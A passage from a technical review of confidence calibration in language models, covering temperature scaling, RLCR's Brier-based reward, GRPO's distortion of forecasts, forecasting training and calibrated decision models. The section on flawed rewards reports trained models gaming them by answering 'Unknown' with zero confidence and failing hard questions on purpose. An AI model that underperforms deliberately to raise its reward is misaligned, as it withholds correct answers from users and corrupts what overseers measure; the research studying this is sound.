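Nakkiran and colleagues tested calibration in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and the smallest did about as well as the largest. Many of the instruction-tuned models were overconfident.

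Among three versions of Mistral-7B, the base model and the one with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the one that had also undergone DPO. This fits the theory, which applies to any training with the cross-entropy loss, including pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. DPO's loss instead rewards the model for predicting annotators' preferences, so it gives the model no incentive to match how often it gives an answer to how likely that answer is to be correct.

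Base models lost their calibration on mathematics when they reasoned before answering, and became underconfident. Suppose 25 of 50 chains of reasoning reach the right answer and the other 25 reach many different wrong ones. The most common answer is right, but the model's confidence in it is only 50%. If most questions look like this, accuracy is close to 100% while average confidence is around 50%. Nakkiran and colleagues found this pattern in base models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

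Under the theory, this failure occurs because a model usually can't tell what its answer to a hard problem will be before working through it, so pretraining had no easy way to correct how often the model gives each answer. To test this, the researchers gave five Qwen2.5 base models a small trainable add-on and trained it to produce the model's eventual answers directly from the question. The less accurately the add-on reproduced the distribution of answers, the worse the model's calibration tended to be.

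Sharpening can therefore improve this measure of calibration when a model reasons. If the most common answer is almost always right, raising its share from 0.5 to 0.9 brings confidence closer to accuracy. The instruction-tuned models were still underconfident on GSM8K when they reasoned, but overconfident on harder, mostly competition-level problems.

Two of the theory's three steps have been proved only in weaker forms, and the theory assumes that the test questions resemble the training text. It also wouldn't predict calibration on questions about common misconceptions, where the answer that appears most often in text may be wrong.

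### Ranking answers

A model with poor calibration can still be useful if it is more confident when it is right. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, give the example of a model that assigns 0.9 to every right answer and 0.8 to every wrong one. These probabilities don't match its accuracy, but rejecting answers below 0.85 removes exactly the wrong ones.

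In one study, 14 chat models answered questions from five multiple-choice datasets without reasoning first, and most were clearly overconfident. For the ten most accurate models, the probability of the chosen letter still separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in 99 of 100 tests. The average AUROC was 0.855 for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.817 for Llama 3 70B, and only 0.518 for Falcon 7B, the least accurate model.

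More accurate models generally ranked their answers better, with a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and AUROC. In one exception, Mixtral 8x7B answered more questions correctly than Llama 3 8B (69% versus 59%) but had a lower AUROC (0.616 versus 0.712). Accuracy had no significant correlation with calibration error.

Plaut and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning distorts a model's information about its uncertainty without erasing it. Their results show that much of this information remains, but they didn't test the base versions of the same models, so they can't tell how much fine-tuning worsened the ranking.

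Huang and colleagues report a much more serious loss using semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's sampled answers spread over different meanings. Its AUROC was 0.78 for base models but 0.51 for instruction-tuned ones, barely better than guessing. When the researchers sampled the same questions again, 68% of the confident errors came out the same.

It is unclear which questions this AUROC covers. The paper reports it alongside an experiment that resampled only the confident errors. If it covers only confident answers, there would be little variation for semantic entropy to measure. The Tülu 3 results also suggest that some ranking survives in the token probabilities. After RLVR, about 87% of the model's confident answers were right, while the paper reports an overall accuracy of 43% to 62%, depending on the questions, for the comparable Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In Ni and colleagues'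 experiment, agreement between samples still ranked factual answers fairly well after GRPO.

Ranking answers by confidence also fails when many have the same confidence, because it can't show which of them are more likely to be wrong. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) found that GPT-4o mini returned a confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o on 22.7%.

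### What a temperature can repair

Temperature scaling fits a single temperature $T$ to examples with known answers, then applies it to new ones. With two options, it divides the log-odds of the chosen answer by $T$. Suppose a base model answers three groups of questions with confidence 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and is right that often in each group. If training multiplies all the log-odds by 2.5, the confidences become 0.73, 0.97 and 0.996. A temperature of 2.5 restores the original values.

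Training with a KL penalty can produce nearly this kind of distortion. When a calibrated model chooses between two answers and its probabilities are near one half, the optimal policy comes close to multiplying the log-odds by $1+1/(2\beta)$. In the earlier example, with β = 0.1, a temperature of 5.9 brings original probabilities of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.80 back to 0.55, 0.60 and 0.78. A single temperature can therefore correct most of the distortion even when a model looks extremely overconfident, but it works less well for high probabilities. An original value of 0.95 comes back as 0.88.

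This repair depends on differences in confidence that survive training. Suppose instead that a model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, and gets 90% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones right. Before training, its confidence matches these rates, but afterwards it is 0.99 on every question. The temperature that best fits these results is about 4.2, which lowers the model's confidence to about 0.75 on every question. That is too low for the easy questions and too high for the hard ones.

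| | Before training | After training | With a temperature of 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence on easy questions | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Confidence on hard questions | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Brier score | 0.165 | 0.245 | 0.188 |

The temperature restores the average level of confidence, so the ECE returns to zero. The AUROC stays at 0.50 because equal inputs give equal outputs. If training had reversed the order, giving 0.97 to the easy questions and 0.99 to the hard ones, every temperature would leave the hard questions on top. (With more than two options, a temperature can swap some questions, because the result also depends on how the remaining probability is divided. But it can't choose the swaps that would put right answers first.)

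A temperature fitted on one task may fail on another. Suppose the model in the same example also has a confidence of 0.99 on a set of legal questions but gets only 55% of them right. The old temperature still turns 0.99 into 0.75, which is 20 points too high. Fitting a new temperature would fix this, but it requires the correct answers to some of the legal questions.

Several groups have therefore let the correction vary. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) predict a separate temperature for each token, because the shift after RLHF differs from case to case. They report 10–50% better calibration than earlier methods on three benchmarks. The theory in *DiCal* (2026) similarly assumes that the scale relating a model's confidence to its accuracy differs for each question.

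A pretrained model can also replace the known answers. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used the pretrained Gemma-3 12B to adjust the confidence of the much larger DeepSeek-V3 on medical questions. The adjusted model had an ECE of 6.7%, compared with 4.4% for Gemma. This approach requires a pretrained model that is well calibrated on the new task.

Temperature scaling sometimes fails even on the task it was fitted to. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) studied models that label texts for qualities such as politeness. In one set of results, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of Qwen2.5-7B only from 0.149 to 0.143, and raised that of Gemma-2 9B from 0.268 to 0.281. Platt scaling, which can also add a constant to the log-odds, reduced the two models' ECE to 0.005 and 0.007. The constant matters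 because, with two options, temperature scaling can't move a confidence from above 0.5 to below it, even if the model is wrong most of the time.

After Platt scaling, Qwen's confidence had the right average level and a nearly perfect ECE, but it hardly distinguished right labels from wrong ones. Its Brier score was 0.237, only slightly better than the 0.25 that a forecaster gets by always saying 0.5. Gemma's Brier score fell to 0.169, so its confidence was more informative.

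*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues) distinguishes between a "calibratable" regime, in which further fine-tuning can bring the ECE to zero, and a "non-calibratable" one. Another option is to leave the token probabilities unchanged and ask the model how confident it is. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), the probabilities GPT-4 wrote out were substantially better calibrated than its token probabilities, even after temperature scaling.

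## Rewarding a stated confidence with a proper scoring rule

When a model writes out its confidence, training can reward the number directly. Ordinary RLVR rewards only the answer, so a model loses nothing by writing "100%" every time. Damani and colleagues changed the reward so that the number counts. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model reasons, gives an answer, discusses what could be wrong with it, and then writes a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

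$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

The first term is the usual reward for correctness, and the second subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence. At a confidence of 0.9, the reward is 0.99 for a right answer and −0.81 for a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.5, it is 0.75 for a right answer and −0.25 for a wrong one.

### Why the best report is the true chance

Suppose an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, where $p$ is the share of right answers among cases that the model can't tell apart. A right answer earns $1-(1-q)^2=2q-q^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$, so the expected reward is

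$$\mathbb{E}[R]=p(2q-q^2)-(1-p)q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The squared term is zero when $q=p$ and positive otherwise, so the best confidence for any answer is its true chance of being right. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the best answer is the one most likely to be right.

In the fault-code example, answering "belt" with a confidence of 0.5 earns an average reward of 0.25, "wire" with 0.3 earns 0.09, and "sensor" with 0.2 earns 0.04. Answering "belt" with a confidence of 1 earns an average reward of 0. The best policy always answers "belt", as it does under RLVR, but also gives a confidence of 0.5.

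The reward needs both terms. With the Brier score alone, the best expected reward for an answer that is correct with probability $p$ is $-p(1-p)$, which is zero whether the answer is certainly right or certainly wrong. A model could therefore get a perfect score by blaming a part that the washing machine doesn't have and stating a confidence of 0.

The logarithmic score has this problem even when the reward for correctness is included at equal weight. At $q=p$, the expected reward is

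$$p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with a confidence of 0, earns 0. Naming the nonexistent part therefore earns more than naming the belt, or than giving any other answer whose chance of being right is below about 0.65. Tripling the reward for correctness lowers this threshold to about 0.13, but no finite reward removes it, because the log penalty for being right grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches 0. Damani and colleagues prove that a proper penalty works with a correctness reward of λ only if, at every confidence, the penalty for being right exceeds the penalty for being wrong by at most λ. For the Brier score, the difference at confidence $q$ is $(1-q)^2-q^2=1-2q$, which is never more than 1, so a correctness reward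 of 1 meets this condition.

### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues compared the RLCR model with the RLVR model described earlier. They asked the RLVR model to state its confidence after each answer, and also trained a second network to predict whether its answers were right. Both models started from Qwen2.5-7B and trained on the same 20,000 HotpotQA questions, many with paragraphs missing, using GRPO with 32 responses per question and no KL penalty. The last three columns of the table show averages over six other tasks, which cover facts, mathematics, science and common sense.

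| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | **63.0%** | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR with a second network | **63.0%** | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | **0.03** | **0.69** | **56.2%** | **0.21** | **0.68** |

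The RLVR model got 37% of its HotpotQA answers wrong, and its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37. A model with the same error rate that always stated 100% confidence would get the same scores. RLCR reduced the ECE to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Most of this improvement came from correcting the overall level of confidence. A model that was right 62% of the time and always wrote "62%" would have a Brier score of 0.24, compared with RLCR's 0.21. The rest came from giving higher confidence to answers that were more likely to be right. RLCR was moderately good at this, with an AUROC of 0.69, slightly below the 0.72 of the RLVR model's answer-token probability.

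On the other tasks, RLVR made the stated confidence worse than the base model's. RLCR roughly halved the base model's calibration error, but an ECE of 0.21 is still large. The proof covers only questions like those in training, so it doesn't guarantee that the stated confidence will be accurate on other kinds of questions. Damani and colleagues checked whether the model's confidences in competing answers to the same question added up to 1. The totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA but often higher on other tasks.

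The reward improved calibration more than the written discussion of uncertainty did. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's ECE rose only to 0.09 when the researchers told it to skip the discussion, and the RLVR model's ECE fell only to 0.34 when they told it to include one.

On mathematics, RLCR lowered the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy. The second network was equally well calibrated and ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67 for RLCR. RLCR did about as well when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples with discussions written by DeepSeek-R1, but the fine-tuning lowered its accuracy on other kinds of tasks from 51% to 44%.

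### Which rewards secure both accuracy and calibration

RLCR's reward is one of many with these two properties. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, characterise the whole family. Let a right answer with confidence $q$ earn $f(q)$ and a wrong one $g(q)$. They require that higher confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises it for a wrong one. The true chance must be a best report, and a likelier answer must never earn less when the model reports it honestly. Smooth functions satisfy all of this exactly when there is a weight $w(q)\ge 0$ such that

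$$f'(q)=(1-q)\,w(q),\qquad g'(q)=-q\,w(q),\qquad f(0)\ge g(0)$$

The first two equations make honesty pay. As $q$ rises, the expected reward changes at the rate

$$p f'(q)+(1-p)g'(q)=(p-q)\,w(q)$$

which is never negative below $p$ and never positive above it. The condition at zero protects accuracy. If the model always reports its true chance, its expected reward rises with $p$ at the rate $f(p)-g(p)$. Since $f$ never falls and $g$ never rises, this gap is smallest at a confidence of 0, so it is enough that a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one there.

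RLCR has $w=2$ and $f(0)=g(0)=0$, so it passes with no margin. Doubling the weight of the Brier score gives $f(0)=-1$, which fails. With the log score, $f(q)$ falls without limit as $q$ approaches 0, so it also fails. RLVR passes in a weak sense, because $w=0$ and the model can state any confidence without affecting its reward.

Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to a quiz in which a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, and abstaining earns 0. Answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above $t$. Stating a confidence of 0.7 under RLCR earns the same reward as taking many such quizzes with different values of $t$, answering when $t$ is below 0.7 and abstaining otherwise.

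Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on several datasets to see whether models exploit the flawed rewards. The table shows the model's accuracy on a version of HotpotQA in which some questions are harder because relevant paragraphs have been removed.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus the Brier score (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
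| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness with the log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Accuracy fell by the largest proportion on the hard questions, where failing deliberately increases the reward most. Some responses said "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Training doesn't always lead to this exploit. Doubling the Brier score in the reward barely reduced accuracy on one mathematics dataset, even on hard problems that the model solved only a third of the time, but it reduced accuracy to zero on another.

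When training is imperfect, rewards that satisfy the conditions can still lead to models whose stated confidence errs in different directions. For example, the pair $f=q$ and $g=q+\ln(1-q)$ penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. Models trained with rewards of this kind tended to be less overconfident than those trained with RLCR's reward.

A reward that only just passes can also work poorly in practice. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, trained Qwen3-8B on open questions about future news, such as who would become a country's next prime minister. With RLCR's reward, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of samples. A guess with a 5% chance of being right, stated with 5% confidence, earns an average of 0.05², or 0.0025, barely more than "Unknown" earns. Chandak and colleagues added a second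 reward for correctness. For a guess with probability $p$ of being right, this raises the expected reward to $p+p^2$, or 0.0525 when $p$ is 5%, without changing which stated confidence maximizes it. The model then answered "Unknown" in only about 4% of samples, and its accuracy improved while its Brier score on the validation questions stayed as good.

### How GRPO can spoil a proper score

Even a sound reward can produce bad forecasts if the training algorithm distorts it. GRPO can do this when it divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. The model answered each question with a single probability, and its reward was the negative Brier score. With ordinary GRPO, 39.3% of its forecasts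 were in the lowest or highest tenth of the probability range, compared with 7.9% without the division. Many of the forecasts under ordinary GRPO were exactly 0 or 1.

A small example shows the cause. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and a group contains two forecasts, 0.7 and 0.8. If the event happens, the Brier penalties are 0.09 and 0.04, so 0.8 is better by 0.05. If it doesn't happen, they are 0.49 and 0.64, so 0.8 is worse by 0.15. On average, 0.8 loses by

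$$0.3\times0.15-0.7\times0.05=0.01$$

as it should. In a group of two, though, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation always gives the better forecast +1 and the worse one −1. The forecast of 0.8 then receives +1 in 70% of cases and −1 in 30%, an average of +0.4, so training reinforces it. The same arithmetic favours 0.9 over 0.8 and 0.99 over 0.9. The occasional large loss that should restrain an overconfident forecaster now counts no more than a frequent small gain.

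For larger groups, Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, derive an approximate formula for the average advantage of a forecast $\hat p$:

$$p\,\frac{r(\hat p,1)-\mu_1}{\sigma_1}+(1-p)\,\frac{r(\hat p,0)-\mu_0}{\sigma_0}$$

Here $r(\hat p,1)$ is the reward if the event happens, and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ are the mean and typical standard deviation of the group's rewards in that case. The symbols with 0 are the same quantities when the event doesn't happen. If the forecasts are spread evenly over the whole range, the two standard deviations are equal and dividing by them does no harm. Once the forecasts cluster above 0.5, $\sigma_0$ becomes larger than $\sigma_1$, which gives less weight to cases where the event doesn't happen.

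For any smooth, strictly proper score, $\sigma_0/\sigma_1$ equals the odds of the current forecast when the forecasts lie close together. The distorted reward then favours a forecast whose odds are the true odds multiplied by the current odds. For an event with a 70% chance, the true odds are 7 to 3. When the forecasts are near 0.70, the favoured odds are 49 to 9, a probability of 0.84. Once the forecasts reach 0.84, the favoured probability becomes 0.93. Once they reach 0.93, it becomes 0.97, and this continues up to the highest value the model can write.

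Bereket and Leskovec found this outcome in a simulation with 20 types of question whose true probabilities they knew. Training with GRPO and the log score as the reward pushed every forecast to 0.99 when the true probability was above 0.5 and to 0.01 when it was below. The expected calibration error was 0.24, compared with 0.002 when they left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards.

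They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether reducing one gene's activity with the gene-editing tool CRISPR would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in other genes. GRPO's ECE on held-out experiments was 0.29, against 0.036 without dividing by the standard deviation. PPO and RLOO, two other common algorithms that don't divide by it, scored 0.038 and 0.040. All four models were right 67–68% of the time when any forecast above 0.5 counted as a yes, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

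Bereket and Leskovec calculated that the Brier score should have the same bias, but they didn't train a model with it. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air under both scores, with and without the division. The division made the forecasts too extreme under either reward but had no significant effect on accuracy. It mainly harmed calibration, and only slightly reduced the model's ability to separate likely events from unlikely ones.

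Damani and colleagues had removed the division from RLCR, following Turtel and colleagues. The RLCR case differs slightly because samples for the same question can contain different answers, some right and some wrong. When all the samples give the same answer, they share one outcome, and the argument about forecasts applies directly.

### Training on real events

Forecasting avoids one of RLCR's difficulties because the question fixes the event. The model can't improve its score by choosing an answer that is sure to be wrong, so the log score is safe to use and a proper score needs no separate reward for correctness.

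Turtel and colleagues tested their Polymarket models on 1,265 questions from after the training period. Their best system, which combined seven forecasts per question, had a Brier score of 0.190 and an ECE of 0.062. OpenAI's much larger o1, a leading model at the time, scored 0.202 and 0.093. Market prices were still clearly better, at 0.151 and 0.043.

*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used the log score to train Qwen3-32B on about 5,000 questions generated from news articles. The model saw only articles from before a cutoff date, and another model determined the outcomes from later articles. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, training improved the Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 and the ECE from 0.218 to 0.104. The Brier score before training was hardly better than the 0.25 that results from always answering 50%.

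All strictly proper scores have the same optimum, but training with them can produce different forecasters because real training stops short of that optimum. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a version of GPT-OSS-120B with each of five scores on the same 7,076 questions and tested each version on 965 others.

| Reward | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
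|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Log score | **0.165** | **0.043** | 0.741 |
| Brier score | **0.165** | 0.057 | **0.751** |
| Spherical score | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Score that stresses low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Score that stresses probabilities near 0.5 | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

The last score hardly distinguishes a forecast of 0.05 from one of 0.15, so it does little to train the model to get low probabilities right, which matters here because most of these events were unlikely. The smaller differences in the table are less reliable because the main comparison used one run per score, and when the researchers repeated the log and Brier runs, small differences in performance changed with the random seed.

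AUROC improved little compared with calibration. A model that always stated 28.5%, the overall frequency of "yes" in the test questions, would get a Brier score of 0.204, and even the best versions scored only about a fifth lower than that.

Newer systems also learn to gather evidence. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to search for information published before a question's cutoff date, with a reward based on the Brier score. On 265 questions, the model scored 0.254, slightly better than the older Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256 but slightly worse than a constant forecast of 50%, which would have scored 0.250. *FutureWorld* (2026) trained agents on a live stream of events for eight consecutive days and reports that their forecasts improved.

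Calibration learned from forecasting can carry over to other tasks. After Chandak and colleagues trained a model to forecast news events, it was also better calibrated on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, and on two sets of exam-style questions, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro.

### Several answers in one response

A single confidence gives little information about the alternatives. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) extends RLCR to responses with several different answers, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared error of the confidences. By the earlier argument, the best response lists the most likely answers and gives each its true probability. For the fault code, it would list the belt at 0.5, the wire at 0.3 and the sensor at 0.2. The text would then contain the whole distribution that RLVR removes from the policy,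 even if the model wrote the same text every time.

Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers per question. On DDXPlus, a medical dataset where one patient can have several correct diagnoses, the model's confidence in its first diagnosis had an ECE of 0.01, compared with 0.16 for a model trained to list three answers without the confidence reward. Its three diagnoses included more correct ones than three separate responses from ordinary RLCR, but its first diagnosis was correct only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for ordinary RLCR.

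The method did worse on HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs. The first answer's ECE was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for single-answer RLCR. Puri and colleagues found that the model's three confidences tended to add up to 1, although the right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time. A calibrated model would have assigned most of the probability to answers it hadn't listed. The reward penalized this error, but the model explored too little during training to correct it.

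### The number is still an action

These rewards turn the written number into a forecast, but the probability of writing that number is still part of a policy. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel et al.) defines the stated probability as the model's action. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. Under RLCR, writing "0.7" earns 0.49 on average, and writing "0.6" or "0.8" earns 0.48. The best policy therefore writes "0.7" with probability 1. If a partly trained model writes "0.7" with probability 0.95, only the 0.7 is an estimate of whether the answer is right, and the 0.95 reflects how far training has concentrated the policy on writing that number.

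The stated number is an action, so a KL penalty pulls it towards the numbers the reference model tends to write, as it does with other actions. By the formula for the tilted optimum, the optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each number by $e^{-(q-p)^2/\beta}$ and rescales. Suppose the true chance is 0.6, and the reference model writes "0.9" with probability 0.80 and "0.6" with probability 0.01. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy is still about 33 times as likely to write "0.9" as "0.6". At β = 0.01, it is about 100 times as likely to write "0.6" as "0.9". Turtel and colleagues left the penalty out of their comparison of scoring rules because it would trade forecast quality for closeness to the reference model.

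The starting point matters even without a penalty, because the gradient for each number is proportional to the probability of writing it. If a model writes "0.95" 99% of the time and "0.6" 1% of the time when the true chance is 0.6, the gradient towards "0.6" is about 25 times weaker than if both were equally common. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that three recent open models start in roughly this state. The models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses, and they gave high numbers for most of their wrong answers too.

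When Wang and colleagues trained one of these models, Qwen3-8B, with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC didn't rise. The model mostly moved probability among a few high numbers until the average was about right. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder of two mathematics benchmarks, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The training they describe includes GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which may have contributed to the high numbers.

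To fix this, they add supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 60% of the responses are right, the right ones get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3, so the average target is still 0.6. They then train on equal numbers of examples for each target, so that the model is trained to write low numbers as well as high ones. Across 16 benchmarks, this improved calibration and ranking for all five reinforcement learning methods they tried, while accuracy stayed about the same.

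## Scoring the probability with which the model answers

A model that accurately states its confidence in writing can still answer "belt" with probability 1, so the answer's probability still doesn't predict whether the answer is correct. In 2026 several groups tried to make that probability predictive again by scoring it directly. Most work with decision models, which choose from a short list of options supplied with the question. A decision model writes no text and returns a probability for every option in one pass. The calling program can then act on a likely option or send an uncertain case to a person.

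*Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (Yuan, 2026) shows that the obvious method, ordinary reinforcement learning with a proper score as the reward, reinforces wrong answers. In this method, the model samples an option, and the training program computes the Brier score of the probability the model gave that option. The table gives an example with four options, where the average reward is 0.82. The last column shows a different reward that avoids the problem.

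| Option | Probability | 1 minus the Brier score | Difference from the average | Correctness minus probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.4 | 0.64 | −0.18 | 0.6 |
| Wrong | 0.3 | 0.91 | +0.09 | −0.3 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | 0.96 | +0.14 | −0.2 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | 0.99 | +0.17 | −0.1 |

For any set of probabilities, the right option has the lowest reward and the least likely wrong option has the highest. A wrong option with probability $p_w$ has a penalty of $p_w^2$, and the right option has a penalty of $(1-p_g)^2$. Since the probabilities add up to 1, $p_w$ can't exceed $1-p_g$, so a wrong option never gets a lower reward than the right one. With only two options, the penalties are equal and the model learns nothing. The log score has the same problem.

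A probability of 0.1 on a wrong option is a good forecast and deserves a good Brier score. It is a mistake, however, to treat that score as a grade for the answer.

Yuan used this reward in one training run on a small decision model built on Qwen3-0.6B, which had already learned its tasks from labelled examples. The model's accuracy at rating sentiment fell from 63.6% to 11.1%, below the roughly 24% expected from guessing. On questions about what a user wants, accuracy fell only from 95.6% to 94.8%. Yuan then simulated one update for each of 42,422 training questions. On rating questions, the update lowered the right option's logit in 70.5% of cases and raised it in 7.7%. On yes-or-no questions, the update never changed anything, as expected from the algebra.

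Adding a reward for correctness, as RLCR does for written confidence, makes the model again favor the option most likely to be right, but doesn't calibrate its probabilities. Suppose option A has a 70% chance of being right, option B has a 30% chance, and the model's probabilities match. If the reward is correctness minus the Brier score, the average reward is 0.49 for A and 0.09 for B. Training therefore keeps raising A's probability, even though 70% is already correct.

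### The missing part of the gradient

If $R(a)$ is the reward for option $a$ and depends on the model's probabilities, the gradient of the expected reward has two parts:

$$\nabla\sum_a p_a R(a)=\sum_a R(a)\,\nabla p_a+\sum_a p_a\,\nabla R(a)$$

The sum with $\nabla p_a$ makes well-rewarded options more likely, and the sum with $\nabla R(a)$ adjusts the probabilities to improve each option's score. Ordinary reinforcement learning leaves out the second sum because it treats the reward as a fixed number set outside the model.

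Yuan's main method, Chosen-Action Proper Scoring (CAPS), keeps only the part that ordinary reinforcement learning leaves out. It scores the probability of the chosen option against the outcome and differentiates the score with respect to that probability. The choice determines which probability the program scores, but earns no reward itself. In the example, sampling the right option now raises its probability, and sampling a wrong option lowers that option's probability. If an option has a chance $c$ of being right and the model sometimes chooses it, its expected penalty is lowest when its probability $p$ equals $c$, however often the model chooses it. For the fault code, the best probabilities are therefore 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

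One can also keep the ordinary update and use correctness minus probability as the reward. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, give a short proof that this works. With $c_a$ equal to 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, the average update is

$$\sum_a p_a(c_a-p_a)\nabla\ln p_a=\sum_a(c_a-p_a)\nabla p_a=-\tfrac12\nabla\sum_a(p_a-c_a)^2$$

This is half the step that would directly reduce the Brier score summed over all options. If the outcome is uncertain, $c_a$ becomes the chance that option $a$ is right. In the fault-code example, the average reward for "belt" is then 0.5 minus the probability the model gives it. When the model's probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, all three average rewards are zero, so the probabilities stop moving. If the probability of "belt" rises to 0.9, its average reward is −0.4, and training pushes the probability back down.

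This reward is proper only because the update ignores how the reward depends on the probabilities, the same omission that stops the Brier reward from working. A policy that actually maximised the expected reward would settle at about 0.42, 0.32 and 0.27, because spreading out the probabilities reduces the amount subtracted. The proof also requires that the training program not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is how GRPO makes forecasts too extreme.

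### Calibrated decision models

Interest in these methods grew after TypeSafe AI released Jev, a commercial decision model, in September 2026. TypeSafe calls its training method "reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions". According to *Typed Decision Models* (2026), an audit of the evidence on such systems, the company has not published the reward, the architecture or the training data. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) describes an open imitation, Eve-RLCD, which combines supervised training with the correctness-minus-probability reward, but it is not known whether Jev uses the same reward.

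If developers know the right label, they can compute the score for every option without sampling one. Antunes and colleagues reject the reward for this reason. Their model routes court communications to departments, and they train it directly with proper scores on synthetic documents whose labels they know. They argue that this reaches the same optimum as the reward would, but without sampling noise.

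Yuan's experiments support them. He continued training the small decision model in five ways, with three runs each. The reinforcement learning and CAPS runs used only whether each sampled option was right, although the labels were available. The table shows the average ECE on four datasets with label sets new to the model, before and after fitting one temperature on the original tasks.

| Further training | ECE | ECE with one temperature |
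|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Reward for correctness | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Correctness minus probability | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| CAPS with the Brier score | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| CAPS with the log score | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Subtracting the probability prevented the damage that the plain correctness reward caused, but no method clearly beat the original model with a temperature. The two rewards led to almost the same accuracy on sentiment ratings, 62.3% and 62.4%, so accuracy alone would not have shown the difference. Yuan also cites OpenJev-RLCD, a separate open imitation of Jev, in which reinforcement learning with a proper score reached 94.6% accuracy on a test of user requests and cross-entropy reached 96.3%.

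Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) report a more favourable comparison in *SanSi*, whose model applies the same layers up to eight times before it answers. They trained one version with cross-entropy plus the Brier score, and switched another to a reward of correctness minus probability after 200 of its 1,000 steps. Over three runs, accuracy was 72.0% for the supervised version and 71.7% for the rewarded version, while the reward lowered the ECE from 0.093 to 0.076. However, the rewarded version gave firm answers to more of the questions that lacked the necessary evidence (21.6%, compared with 17.5%).

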